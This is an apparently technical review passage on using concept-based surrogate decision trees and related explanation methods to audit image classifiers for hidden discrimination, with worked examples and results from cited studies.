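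Rane and colleagues did not grow any trees, but the consequence for trees is clear. If nearly all the melanomas in the audit pictures carry a lens and few other lesions do, a network that recognises melanoma properly will mostly predict "melanoma" when a lens is present. The tree can then split on "lens?" with high fidelity, giving the false impression that the network relies on the lens. For the hospital classifier, the auditor could guard against this by using audit pictures in which long hair is equally common among doctors and nurses. If the network does not use hair or anything that goes with it, the hair question should then disappear from the tree. But choosing such pictures requires the same labels as comparing error rates directly.

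Two tests on brain scans give some support to each side of the dispute. In one, a network identified binge drinkers among middle-aged and older people with 60.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. ICON identified sex, out of 30 candidate concepts, as the main influence on the network's output. When the network was retrained on a subset in which sex was not correlated with drinking, its accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent. The smaller training set may explain some of the drop, but the result supports the hope that an explanation can pick out a protected attribute from a long list.

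The other network estimated people's age. Apart from age, linear detectors ranked employment status first and sex second. Yet the network's error barely changed on a set of scans with an unusual mix of the sexes, and a statistical test found no dependence of its estimates on sex given age and the other concepts. The same kind of detector that concept trees use had wrongly suggested that the network relied on sex, a protected attribute.

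ICON also has weaknesses. In simulated pictures where Rane and colleagues knew the right answer, its error in the layer before the output was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far from exact, though the best alternative had an error of 0.39. ICON also assigns variation that concepts share to the stronger concept, which Rane and colleagues acknowledge is a convention. This reduces false alarms, but a weak reliance on sex could be counted as part of a stronger reliance on hair, and someone looking for discrimination may prefer a false alarm to a missed case. Finally, ICON can show that the list of concepts is incomplete, but not which concept is missing.

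### What yes-or-no answers leave out

A split can mislead even when the detector is correct and the network really uses the concept, because most concept trees record only whether a concept is present. Suppose the hospital classifier labels people "doctor" if they have a stethoscope round their neck and "nurse" if it is lying on a desk. Out of 100 portraits with a stethoscope, 60 show it round the neck and 40 show it on a desk. A tree that tests only for a stethoscope gives all 100 the same label, so it can match the network on at most 60 of them. If "desk" is also on the list of concepts, the program will split on it and separate the portraits almost perfectly. The reader would conclude that the network associates desks with nurses, when it responds to where the stethoscope is.

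Chyung and colleagues' method averages each feature map over the whole picture, so it loses position before the detector produces its output. Rathore and Tadepalli's relations between parts, such as "head above body", restore some of this information, though not for things in the background. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) presents CAVLI, which keeps track of position by dividing a picture into small regions. It finds the regions most closely associated with a concept and those most involved in the classification, then measures how far they overlap. For a picture classified as "cow", this can suggest whether the grassland contributed. But overlap cannot express "round the neck" or separate properties found in the same place, such as the length and colour of someone's hair.

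Gupta and Kumar tested the effect of position directly by pasting a patch that suited a filter into a different part of the picture. The filter's activation at the original place hardly changed, and they conclude that the filter is sensitive to location. This result is hard to interpret, because one would have to measure the activation at the new place to know whether the filter had detected the patch there.

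A yes-or-no answer also omits how strongly a concept is present, though this may matter less. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) recorded features as on or off when matching them to labelled attributes. In tests with edited pictures, these matches held up better than those from a method that used the features' strengths.

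### Sparse autoencoders

Since about 2023, much of the research on mixed neurons has turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features from a large dictionary, with only a few features active for each picture. If x is the list of activations, the extra network computes

z = ReLU(W(x − b)) and x ≈ Dz + b

Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and each column of D is that feature's pattern of activations. Training adjusts W, D and b to reproduce x as closely as possible while keeping most of z at zero. TreeICE's factorisation works in a similar way, but with a few dozen concepts at most. A sparse autoencoder can have more features than the layer has neurons, so it can separate clocks from cauliflowers even though they share a filter. Each of them also activates other filters, and each combination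 can have its own column in D. A tree could use the numbers in z as inputs instead of the filters' outputs.

Researchers usually name the features by looking at the pictures that activate them most. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this works only if the feature responds to a particular place in the picture. Features that depend on the whole picture may be impossible to name this way, which is a problem for an auditor who suspects that the classifier relies on lighting or image quality.

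Looking at a feature in several ways rules out more readings of it than any one way could alone. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on a ResNet-18 that sorts pictures into ten classes. For one feature, a program started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to activate the feature more, until the image showed the dimpled surface of a golf ball. Heat maps of a golfing picture showed one feature active over the whole ball, another on its surface, and two more on parts of the club. Even with both kinds of image, an auditor could be unsure whether a feature represents long hair or a woman's face, because the two would appear together in many of them.

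### Removing a feature from the network

Wan and colleagues sort explanation methods by whether they observe associations, intervene in the network or consider how the network's answer would change for an altered picture. A tree grown from recorded answers only observes associations. Finding out whether the network uses a concept requires changing something and running the network again, as Hada and colleagues did when they silenced groups of features.

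Flovik weakens a feature by changing the weights in the network's last layer:

new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 − α|c|)

Here c is the feature's contribution to the activation that the weight multiplies, and α is the strength of the intervention. If the old weight is 2 and the contribution is 0.5, the new weight is 1 when α = 1 and 0 when α = 2. Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced the network's accuracy on churches to almost zero but hardly affected the other classes.

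Another feature responded to towers, both on churches and on old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps but barely affected its recognition of churches. A tree that separated churches from most other things by the presence of a tower could therefore have high fidelity even though the network can recognise churches without that feature. Flovik attributes this to the many other recognisable features of churches, such as stained glass. The tower may still contribute to the "church" classification when it is present, and suppression tests in general can miss such contributions. If the hospital classifier relied equally on hair and make-up, removing either one might change few labels, and both would seem harmless.

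The test is only as precise as the direction used to represent the feature. Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40 per cent of the blond portraits and 0.5 per cent of the others, and often added a white box to the pictures with a timestamp. A VGG16 trained on these portraits used the timestamp as a sign of blond hair. When they removed the timestamp using an ordinary linear detector's direction, the network became slightly more robust to misleading timestamps but much less accurate on pictures without timestamps, because the removal had damaged other concepts. With the perpendicular directions, the network did well both on pictures with misleading timestamps and on pictures without any. An auditor who removed "long hair" with an ordinary direction might also remove some of the network's information about sex, and could not tell which of the two removals had changed the labels.

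Removing many connections at once gives even less precise evidence. Mu and colleagues cut the connections that, by their analysis, lead from one concept to another. In a network that sorts digits into odd and even, cutting close to 30 per cent of the connections in this way reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent, the level of guessing, while cutting nearly 95 per cent of the other connections left it at about 60 per cent. In a network that separates carnivores from herbivores, accuracy fell as low as 40 per cent. The classes were divided 60 to 40, so a network that always gave the rarer answer would score the same, though Mu and colleagues see the result as a sign of serious damage to the network's reasoning. The experiments show that the connections matter as a group, but not that "quadrupedal" is the right name for what passes through them.

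### Changing the picture

An edited picture can test a split's label and the network at the same time. In the hair example, the auditor would take a portrait of a long-haired woman and make two versions, one with only her hair cut short and one with a man who has the same long hair. The network's prediction changes for the first version but not the second, so the network uses hair. A detector correctly labeled "woman" should change its output only for the second version, so the label is wrong if the detector responds to the haircut.

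This requires an editor that changes one thing at a time, but image generators learn from the same correlated pictures as classifiers. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an editor trained on CelebA. When it changes whether a person is male, it leaves hair length unchanged, because CelebA contains long-haired men, but it removes make-up. If a classifier's answer then changed, make-up could be the reason. An older editor in the same comparison produced the desired answer from the classifier in about 75 per cent of cases, but did so by pasting facial hair onto women's faces. An auditor may have to choose between an editor that avoids unusual combinations and one that produces unrealistic pictures.

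To remove bad edits, Jung and colleagues filtered their edited portraits and then had annotators check that the person's apparent sex had changed and that features such as blond or grey hair had not. This makes the test more reliable, but the annotators can only catch unwanted changes in the features on their list.

Edited pictures can still help repair classifiers. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) describes how adding or removing features such as make-up or a fringe changes a face classifier's score. Adding the edited pictures to the training data raised a gender classifier's accuracy from 91 to 95 per cent for make-up, and an age classifier's accuracy from 68 to 96 per cent for a fringe.

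Klotz and colleagues used pairs of edited pictures for the most direct test so far of whether the features of sparse autoencoders deserve their names. They first matched features to attributes that people had labelled in photographs of birds, allowing up to three features per attribute. They then had an image editor change a single attribute of a bird, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked the results by program and by hand. A second collection consisted of everyday scenes with one kind of object removed. For the birds, the score is

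score = average change in the added attribute − average change in the removed one

where each attribute counts as 1 if any of its features is active and 0 if none is. If "spotted" always switches on and "plain" always switches off, the score is 1 − (−1) = 2. If the features do not respond to the edits, it is 0.

Trained autoencoders scored clearly above zero, while untrained ones and random activations scored close to zero. This supports the view that at least some of a network's features correspond to things people can name. But a feature that matched a label well in ordinary photographs did not always respond to the edit. With one common type of autoencoder, the match to bird attributes kept improving as the dictionary grew, up to 2,048 features, while the score in the editing test peaked early and then fell sharply. In the everyday scenes, the two measures were almost unrelated or moved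 in opposite directions, depending on the matching method. A tree learner chooses its splits by how well they match labels in ordinary pictures, so critics can fairly say that its choices may fail in the same way.

The test also casts doubt on an earlier finding. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that larger dictionaries contain more features with a single meaning. It scores each feature by the similarity of the images that activate it most strongly. Klotz and colleagues found that this score, averaged over all features, hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, though they concede that its inventors did not design it for averaging.

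Both networks that Klotz and colleagues examined were transformers, so the exact results may not hold for CNNs. Linear detectors trained on the labels also matched the bird attributes clearly better than any of the autoencoders did. An auditor who already suspects that a classifier relies on long hair should therefore train a detector for it and test that detector on pairs of portraits that differ only in the hair. A sparse autoencoder is more useful for finding features that nobody has thought to list, and these features need the same test before anyone relies on their names.

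## Whether a discriminatory rule appears in the tree

An auditor can miss an unfair rule even if every detector responds to exactly what its name describes. The tree-growing program chooses the questions that best separate the network's labels over the whole collection. A rule that harms a small share of the people in the pictures improves this separation very little, so the program can omit it and still produce a tree with high fidelity.

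### The white-coat example

Suppose the auditor of the hospital classifier has 1,000 photographs of staff, half of men and half of women, and perfect detectors for white coats and for the person's sex. The network labels the photographs as follows.

| Photographs | Number | Labelled "doctor" | Labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in white coats | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Women in white coats | 250 | 200 | 50 |
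| Men without coats | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Women without coats | 250 | 0 | 250 |

A split on coats puts 450 "doctor" and 50 "nurse" labels in one branch and only "nurse" labels in the other. The average Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the branches are, is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.09. A split on sex gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.49, barely below the 0.495 before splitting. The program therefore splits on coats first. If it stops there, the tree has a fidelity of 95 per cent but no split on sex, even though the network labels 20 per cent of the women in coats "nurse" and none of the men in coats.

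A depth limit of one level would produce this tree. With a second level, the program could split the people in coats by sex, which lowers the average impurity from 0.09 to 0.08. But "doctor" is the majority label among both the men and the women in coats, so both new leaves carry that label and the tree still misclassifies the same 50 photographs. Many programs prune a finished tree by removing splits that contribute too little. Pruning based on errors removes the split on sex because it corrects none, while pruning based on impurity keeps it only if the penalty for an extra leaf is below 0.01. The sparse oblique tree method of Hada and colleagues would also remove the split, because it penalises every weight and rewards only corrected labels.

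*Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) treats pruning as unnecessary in a surrogate tree, whose purpose is to approximate the network as closely as possible. An unpruned tree would keep a split on sex, but people can read only small trees, and other limits on size can also exclude a discriminatory rule.

One such limit is a minimum number of examples per leaf. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 10 per cent of the training examples for most of the trees it compares, to keep the methods similarly complex. For the hospital's photographs, that would be 100 per leaf. If the 50 women labelled "nurse" were exactly the people in coats who wore headscarves, a split on headscarves would raise fidelity to 100 per cent, but the program could not make that split because one leaf would hold only 50 photographs.

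Mairhöfer and colleagues point out that CART can favour features with many possible split points, since each one is another chance to find a large drop in impurity. A yes-or-no label for sex can be split in only one way, while a graded concept score, like those in TreeICE, can be split between any two neighbouring values. The tree may therefore split on a graded feature instead of sex, even if the graded feature is no more informative.

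Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 methods for explaining random forests, which are models made of many decision trees. Because a forest's splits are visible, they could check whether an explanation used the same variables as the forest, as well as whether it gave the same predictions. Methods that did well on one measure often did worse on the other. In two simulations, the method that best matched the forest's use of variables matched its predictions least. They conclude that similar predictions alone are not enough to explain a forest. An auditor of a CNN has more reason for caution, because a CNN has no list of named variables to compare with the tree.

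### Fidelity by group

Calculating fidelity separately for each group would expose the omission in the white-coat example. The tree agrees with the network on 100 per cent of the men, 90 per cent of the women and 80 per cent of the women in coats.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved how such differences distort an audit. They use the parity gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a certain label. If we count "doctor" as 1 and "nurse" as 0, the tree's error on a picture is its label minus the network's. Then

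tree's parity gap − network's parity gap = average error in one group − average error in the other

The proof is to write each of the tree's labels as the network's label plus an error, average over each group and subtract one group's average from the other's. In the example, the network labels 50 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women "doctor", a gap of 10 points. The tree labels 50 per cent of each group "doctor", so its gap is zero. The difference comes from the 50 women, out of 500, whom the tree wrongly labels "doctor".

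Equal fidelity for both sexes does not guarantee that the tree's parity gap is right, because the errors in this formula can be positive or negative. Suppose a tree wrongly labelled 25 women "doctor" and 25 men "nurse". Its fidelity would be 95 per cent for both sexes, but its parity gap would again be wrong by 10 points. The auditor should therefore count the disagreements in each direction separately.

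Balagopalan and colleagues measured these differences on four tables of personal data. The results below are for small decision trees that imitate a neural network. They are in percentage points, averaged over five runs. Where the data has more than two groups, the last two columns are averages over all pairs of groups.

| What the network predicts | Groups | Fidelity of the worst group below the average | Difference in fidelity between groups | Difference in average error between groups |
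|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 2 (sex) | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5 (race) | 11.5 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Death in intensive care | 2 (sex) | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Reoffending | 2 (race) | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

By the theorem, the last column also gives the trees' error in the parity gap. This error is under two points for three of the four tables, so a tree would usually show a large gap fairly accurately. The exception is the bar exam, where fidelity for one racial group was 11.5 points below the tree's average fidelity, which is the figure normally reported.

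The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the minority. In the income data it must have been the larger group, because its fidelity was only 1.1 points below the average but 3.4 points below the other group's. An auditor who checked only the smaller group would have missed the larger group's lower fidelity.

The differences tended to be largest for the least fair networks, which are the ones an auditor most needs to understand. When Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the bar-exam network to be fairer, the difference in fidelity fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the difference in a second measure, how well the tree ranks people by the network's labels, grew from 5.8 to 7.0 points. They also tried growing the trees on equal numbers of people from each group, but this did not reliably help and in one case made the gap much larger. It could not help in the white-coat example, because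 the groups there are already equal in size.

These figures come from tabular data, and similar measurements for concept trees on photographs would be valuable. More recent work on other simple surrogates confirms that a surrogate can match a model well on average but poorly in parts of the data. *Faithful to What?* (2025) tested a linear model that imitated a neural network for predicting Californian house prices. The linear model's fidelity score fell to 0.289 at the low-income end of the data but stayed stable at the high-income end.

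*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) describes a related problem with local surrogates, which imitate a classifier only near one input. Most test points lay some distance from that input, where the surrogate agreed better with the classifier, so the average agreement overstated agreement at the input the surrogate was meant to explain.

The mix of pictures has the same effect on the hospital's tree. If 450 of the 500 people in coats were men and 50 were women, and the network still labelled a fifth of those women "nurse", the tree would be wrong about ten photographs. Fidelity would rise to 99 per cent even though the network treated women in coats the same way as before.

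### Class proportions and forced splits

State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) explain in *REASONX* that the share of the majority label at a leaf of a surrogate tree estimates the chance that the network gives that label to a picture that reaches the leaf. At the coat leaf this share is 90 per cent. It does not show who is in the other 10 per cent, so the auditor should look at those 50 photographs. All 50 show women, so sex may explain why their label differs, which it would not if 25 showed men and 25 showed women.

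The auditor can also force a split of every leaf on a suspected attribute, even if the program would not have chosen it. Among the people in coats, 0 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women are labelled "nurse". If the final tree leaves out the split to stay readable, the auditor can still report both percentages beside the leaf.

Forcing a split on sex at the leaves can reveal more than forcing it at the root. Suppose the network also labelled 50 of the women without coats "doctor". It would then label exactly half of the men and half of the women "doctor", so a split on sex at the root would show no difference. Splits at the leaves would show that whether someone wears a coat determines the label for every man but not for every woman. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, use the term "procedural bias" for a model reasoning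 differently about different groups, and warn that this can happen even when the model's outputs meet the usual fairness criteria. In the hospital example, comparing error rates within each job would probably also expose the problem, provided that wearing a coat depends on the job.

Small leaves limit what a forced split can detect. If only ten women wore coats and the network had a 20 per cent chance of labelling each one "nurse", the chance that it labelled none of them "nurse" would be about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). Conversely, testing many attributes at many leaves will produce some differences by chance, so the auditor should check any surprising difference on new photographs.

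### Trees that change with the sample

A question can also be missing from the tree because a similar question scored slightly better. Suppose the detectors for "woman" and "long hair" give different answers on 100 of 1,000 portraits. If "yes" counts as "nurse", exactly one detector matches the network's label on each of those 100. If "woman" matches on 52 and "long hair" on 48, and the errors are spread evenly over the two labels, the program puts "woman?" at the root. Had the auditor collected three different portraits, the count could have been 49 to 51, and the program would have put "long hair?" there instead. Once either question is at the root, the other usually adds little further down and may not appear, so its absence is no evidence that the network doesn't use that feature.

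Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, describe the extreme case, in which two features carry exactly the same information. A model that uses one feature then makes the same predictions as a model that uses the other, so both score the same on any measure of fidelity.

A change at the root affects the whole tree, because every node below it receives different pictures. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) warn that what people learn from a surrogate tree may depend more on the sample used to grow it than on the model it imitates. Their remedy is to have the model label more made-up examples until a new sample would very probably produce the same split.

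Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, measured how unstable surrogate trees are. They trained a random forest to classify breast tumours, kept it fixed, and grew 100 trees of depth three to imitate it. Each tree was grown from a fresh sample that started with 1,000 made-up examples. They counted two trees as the same if they used the same features in the same places, even with different thresholds. On mammography data, the most common tree appeared in 44 of the 100 runs. The root split on the tumour's shape in at least 64 runs and on its margin in at least 27. On measurements of cell nuclei, the most common tree appeared in only 11 runs. The features that varied between those trees included the radius, perimeter and area of the nuclei, which all measure size.

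Larger samples can make the result repeatable. If d is the observed difference in average error between the best tree and a rival, and σ is how much that difference varies from one example to the next, the number of examples needed is

n > 2Z²σ² / d²

where Z is 1.645 for a 5 per cent risk that a new sample would favour the rival. With σ = 0.5 and d = 0.01, this is about 13,500 examples, and halving d to 0.005 raises it to about 54,000. When Zhou, Xu and Hooker let the sample grow to as many as 100,000, the most common tree appeared in all 100 runs on the mammography data and in 94 on the cell data.

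A repeatable tree can still mislead. A huge sample ensures that the same question is chosen every time, even if it scores only slightly better than another. If "long hair?" narrowly beat "woman?" in every run, the auditor would see a stable tree with no question about sex.

An auditor can't produce 100,000 examples as easily for an image classifier, because a CNN needs pixels. A program can make up a row of tumour measurements, but a made-up list of answers about coats and hair contains no pixels. The practical alternative is to draw, say, 100 samples of 1,000 photographs each from the existing set, with replacement, and grow a tree from each sample. The auditor then counts how often each question appears and adds up the counts for related questions. If "woman?", "long hair?" and "make-up?" were each at the root of about a third of the trees, each would look unimportant on its own, even though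 every tree had a question closely related to sex at its root.

Trees can also differ in their questions but sort the pictures similarly. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) therefore defines stability by how a tree divides the data. It compares two trees by the share of all pairs of examples that both trees put together or both keep apart. The tree whose only question is "woman?" and the tree whose only question is "long hair?" disagree on 100 of 1,000 portraits, so this share is 82 per cent. A high share when the questions differ suggests that the questions are stand-ins for each other.

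In ordinary decision trees, the choice of splits can greatly affect predictions for individuals. Cavus (2026), in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, repeatedly redrew the uncertain labels in three credit and banking datasets and grew a new tree each time. Changes in the tree's structure caused 7 to 15 times as much variation in people's predicted probabilities as noise within the leaves did. A surrogate tree should be somewhat more stable, because a trained network always gives the same label to the same image, but the choice of images still varies.

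A surrogate with high fidelity can still be unstable. *φ-Table* (2025) reports tests of linear surrogates. One surrogate, for housing data, had moderate fidelity but the least stable weights, while another, for bicycle rentals, had the lowest fidelity but fairly stable weights. An auditor should therefore report both fidelity and stability. However, resampling cannot recover a rule that pruning removes. In the white-coat example, a program that prunes by counting errors would leave sex out of almost every tree.

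### What a visible split on sex proves

A correctly labelled split on sex shows that the network's labels differed between the men and women in the auditor's pictures that reached that node, which anyone can confirm by counting. The split does not show that the network detects sex, because a network that responded to a proxy such as long hair could give the same labels and lead to the same tree.

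The split also does not prove that the network makes unfair mistakes, because the 50 women in coats whom it labels "nurse" may all be nurses. To check, the auditor needs to know each person's true job, but the tree contains only the network's labels.

A tree without such a split is even weaker evidence. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (2021) notes that explanations do not necessarily preserve the fairness properties of the model they describe. Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that no explanation produced after training can certify that a model decides fairly, because observed inputs and outputs are not enough to determine this without causal assumptions. This strong claim is only about certification, so a split on sex, or a forced split with a large difference, is still a good reason to investigate a classifier.

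### Who should choose the pictures

A tree's fidelity, its questions and the class proportions at its leaves all depend on the pictures used to grow and test it. Whoever controls the audit data can therefore influence what a surrogate tree shows, as Wilhelm and Zweig found in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024). So auditors should choose the data themselves instead of accepting it from the hospital or company that built the classifier. They should decide which groups to compare before they see a tree, gather enough pictures of each combination that matters, such as women in white coats, and keep some pictures back to test whatever the tree suggests.

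## Whether people find unwanted features with trees

A tree with a correctly labelled question about long hair helps detect discrimination only if somebody reads the question and objects to it. None of the studies of surrogate trees described so far gave people a tree and asked them to find an objectionable question in it. The closest test used trees that predict when a network is wrong instead of which label it gives, and the unwanted features found with them were things like dog collars.

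### Trees that predict errors

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called Barlow. For one class of pictures at a time, such as purses, Barlow grows a decision tree that separates the pictures the network labelled correctly from those it labelled incorrectly.

The features for the tree come from a second network, a ResNet-50 trained to be robust. In robust training, a program looks for the small change to a picture's pixels that would most increase the network's error, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered picture correctly too. The features of robust networks tend to be easier to recognise than those of ordinary networks. Barlow uses the 2,048 features in the last layer before the class scores.

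Barlow shows what a feature responds to by displaying the six pictures that activate it most, a heat map for each, and a copy of each whose pixels a program has changed to amplify the feature. For one feature, the heat maps marked a monkey's body in one picture, its tail in another and its face in a third. The amplified copies exaggerated the limbs and tail, which suggested that the feature responds to those.

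Barlow then keeps the 20 features with the highest mutual information with the errors, meaning those that reveal most about whether the network was wrong, and grows a tree of at most three levels. The user can group pictures by their true class, to study what the network misses, or by the class it predicted, to study its false alarms. Three measures describe the result:

error rate of a leaf = errors in the leaf / pictures in the leaf

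error coverage of a leaf = errors in the leaf / all errors in the group

average leaf error rate = sum over all leaves of (error rate × error coverage)

An ordinary ResNet-50 mislabelled 30.85 per cent of ImageNet's purses. Barlow split them on a feature that seems to respond to buckles. Where the feature was weak, the error rate was 41.79 per cent, and that leaf held 64.09 per cent of all the errors. The other leaf held the remaining 35.91 per cent, which implies an error rate of about 21.0 per cent. The average leaf error rate is therefore

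0.4179 × 0.6409 + 0.210 × 0.3591 ≈ 0.343

or about 3.5 points above the base rate. The usual measures for a classifier would make this tree look worthless. The network is right about most pictures in both leaves, so a tree forced to choose would predict "right" everywhere and catch no errors at all.

In the dog-collar case, the group consists of pictures that the network labelled "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog. The label was wrong for 20.93 per cent of these pictures overall and for 31.84 per cent of those with a weak collar feature. The feature was weak in 45.61 per cent of the wrongly labelled pictures and, as these figures imply, in about 26 per cent of the correctly labelled ones. Singla and colleagues describe the link between the weak feature and the errors as a correlation. They are right to be cautious, because a network that ignored collars would produce the same result if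 ridgebacks wore them more often than the animals it mistook for ridgebacks. The feature also belongs to the robust network, so the network under study may not have it.

An error tree can still find a rule that a faithful surrogate tree omits. Suppose everyone in a white coat in the hospital's 1,000 photographs is a doctor and everyone else is a nurse. The network's only errors are then the 50 women in coats whom it labels "nurse", a base error rate of 5 per cent. Given good features for coats and sex, two levels of splits isolate the 250 women in coats, a group that contains all of the errors and has an error rate of 20 per cent. The average leaf error rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20, whereas the split on sex added nothing to the surrogate tree's fidelity. However, the auditor needs to know everyone's true job to build an error tree.

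### What people saw in the features

Singla and colleagues first tested whether people could describe the features. They showed 1,200 feature visualisations to 312 online workers and collected 5,971 answers, almost always five per feature. For more than 800 features, average ratings for ease of understanding and for confidence were both above 3 out of 5. Workers found heat maps most useful in 43 per cent of answers, the amplified pictures in 18 per cent, and the two together in 32 per cent.

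Workers sometimes disagreed about what a feature showed even when they found it easy to describe. For one such feature, which came from pictures the network had labelled "scuba diver", the five descriptions were "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face". If five auditors disagreed this much about a feature in the hospital classifier, each would then compare a different set of people.

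The second study is closer to an audit. In hour-long sessions, fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft imagined that their team was about to deploy a robust ResNet-50 and wanted to know where it failed. Each practitioner inspected two groups of pictures, using a tree of depth two for each group. At every node they could see the error rate, the error coverage, the pictures and a visualisation of the feature.

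Participants noticed several unwanted features. One said that a feature used for seat belts "looks like a hair detector" and should not be used for that class. Another suspected that the network recognised water jugs only in professional photographs or against a clean background. A third wanted to check whether most of the tiger cats in the training data had a green background and, if so, to add more varied pictures. Collecting data was the most popular remedy overall.

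All 14 participants could describe the features in at least one of their two groups, but four could not describe those in the other. Some of the features they struggled with combined two things, such as sky and wires. In other cases, participants could not work out how a feature's appearance related to its activation, and they wanted more than five examples.

This is the best evidence so far that people can use a tree to find unwanted features, but it is weaker than it looks. The first group was always one whose main features crowd workers had found easy to describe. Singla and colleagues did not compare the participants with practitioners who simply looked through the network's mistakes. Later critics point out that they also did not check whether the participants' diagnoses were correct.

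### Whether people's conclusions are correct

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can correctly describe a network's failures using slice discovery, in which a program groups pictures with many errors and a person says what the pictures have in common. Fifteen computer-science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 pictures and wrote down where they thought a ResNet-18 failed to detect objects such as trains and broccoli. Johnson and colleagues then collected pictures that matched each description. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on these pictures was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the class.

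Only 70 of the 136 testable descriptions were correct. The proportion correct was 73 per cent for groups made by the program Domino, 49 per cent for those made by another program, PlaneSpot, and 35 per cent for random selections of mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and the random selections was statistically significant.

Descriptions that fitted a group well, matching at least 15 of its 20 pictures, were correct 60 per cent of the time, about the same as for the two programs overall. The programs look for errors, so they can pick an unrepresentative sample. For example, 20 mislabelled doctors with glasses are not evidence that glasses cause errors if the network correctly labels most other doctors who wear them. All three students who saw the same group gave equivalent descriptions in only a quarter of cases.

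A leaf in Barlow's tree should mislead less in this respect, because it contains every picture below the feature's threshold, including those the network labelled correctly. The reader still has to name the feature, and the leaf's error rate may differ from the rate for the group that the name describes. An auditor who calls a feature "long hair" should therefore measure the error rate for long-haired people before reporting it.

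Studies of trees that explain predictions suggest that people often like trees more than they learn from them, although TreeICE did help people predict a network's labels. Wan and colleagues surveyed people about neural-backed decision trees, asking which explanation they trusted more when a tree and an ordinary network gave the same label. Of the 374 who chose one, 65.9 per cent preferred the tree's path to the network's heat map. When the label was wrong, the share rose to 73.5 per cent.

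*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation, including ProtoTree, on nearly 1,000 people. ProtoTree's full tree for birds had 511 nodes and overwhelmed participants in a pilot study, so the researchers let people decide only the last two nodes on a path. Across the methods, participants found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When choosing the correct prediction from four explained ones, they were right only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* asks people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale and hides the activation values that prototype methods rely on. A better questionnaire might improve the scores, but the full tree would still be too large for people to follow.

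More generally, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey which found that user studies often have inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance. It also describes an experiment with 100 people in which larger explanations made participants slower and less satisfied.

A proper test would specify the unwanted feature in advance and check whether people object to it. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) describes such a test, but for a digital assistant rather than images. Participants were meant to reject a suggestion if its path through a decision tree included an irrelevant feature, such as rush-hour traffic. A few people found it easier to memorise all the correct explanations than to learn the rule, so the researchers changed the explanations and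 enlarged the tree.

*DEXTER* (2025) tested a case closer to discrimination. The researchers trained an image classifier with and without a planted gender bias and asked 100 online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the written reports reflected whether the bias was present. However, the reports already described the classifier's behaviour in words, whereas someone reading a tree has to draw the conclusion alone.

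### Right answers for the wrong reason

Error trees miss an unwanted feature if it causes no errors in the auditor's photographs, but surrogate trees can still reveal it. Suppose every nurse in the photographs has long hair and no doctor does. A network that uses only hair length then labels everyone correctly, so an error tree has nothing to split. A surrogate tree with a good detector for long hair would split on that feature at the root.

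Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, raise this objection to Barlow and choose features without using the errors. For each class, they take the pictures that a robust network assigns to it and compute

importance = average activation of the feature × its weight in the class score

Online workers labelled the five most important features for each of 232 ImageNet classes as part of the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 features, from 93 classes, were spurious, meaning they were not part of the main object. All five features were spurious for "seat belt", "miniskirt" and "space bar", which fits the practitioner's remark about the hair detector.

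To test whether ordinary networks rely on the same features, Singla and Feizi added noise to the areas that the heat maps highlighted. A standard ResNet-50 correctly labelled 95.4 per cent of the test pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on a spurious area such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a part of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. An error tree would have had little data from which to learn about this reliance on spurious areas, because the network mislabelled very few of the original pictures.

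### Adding the suspected feature to a picture

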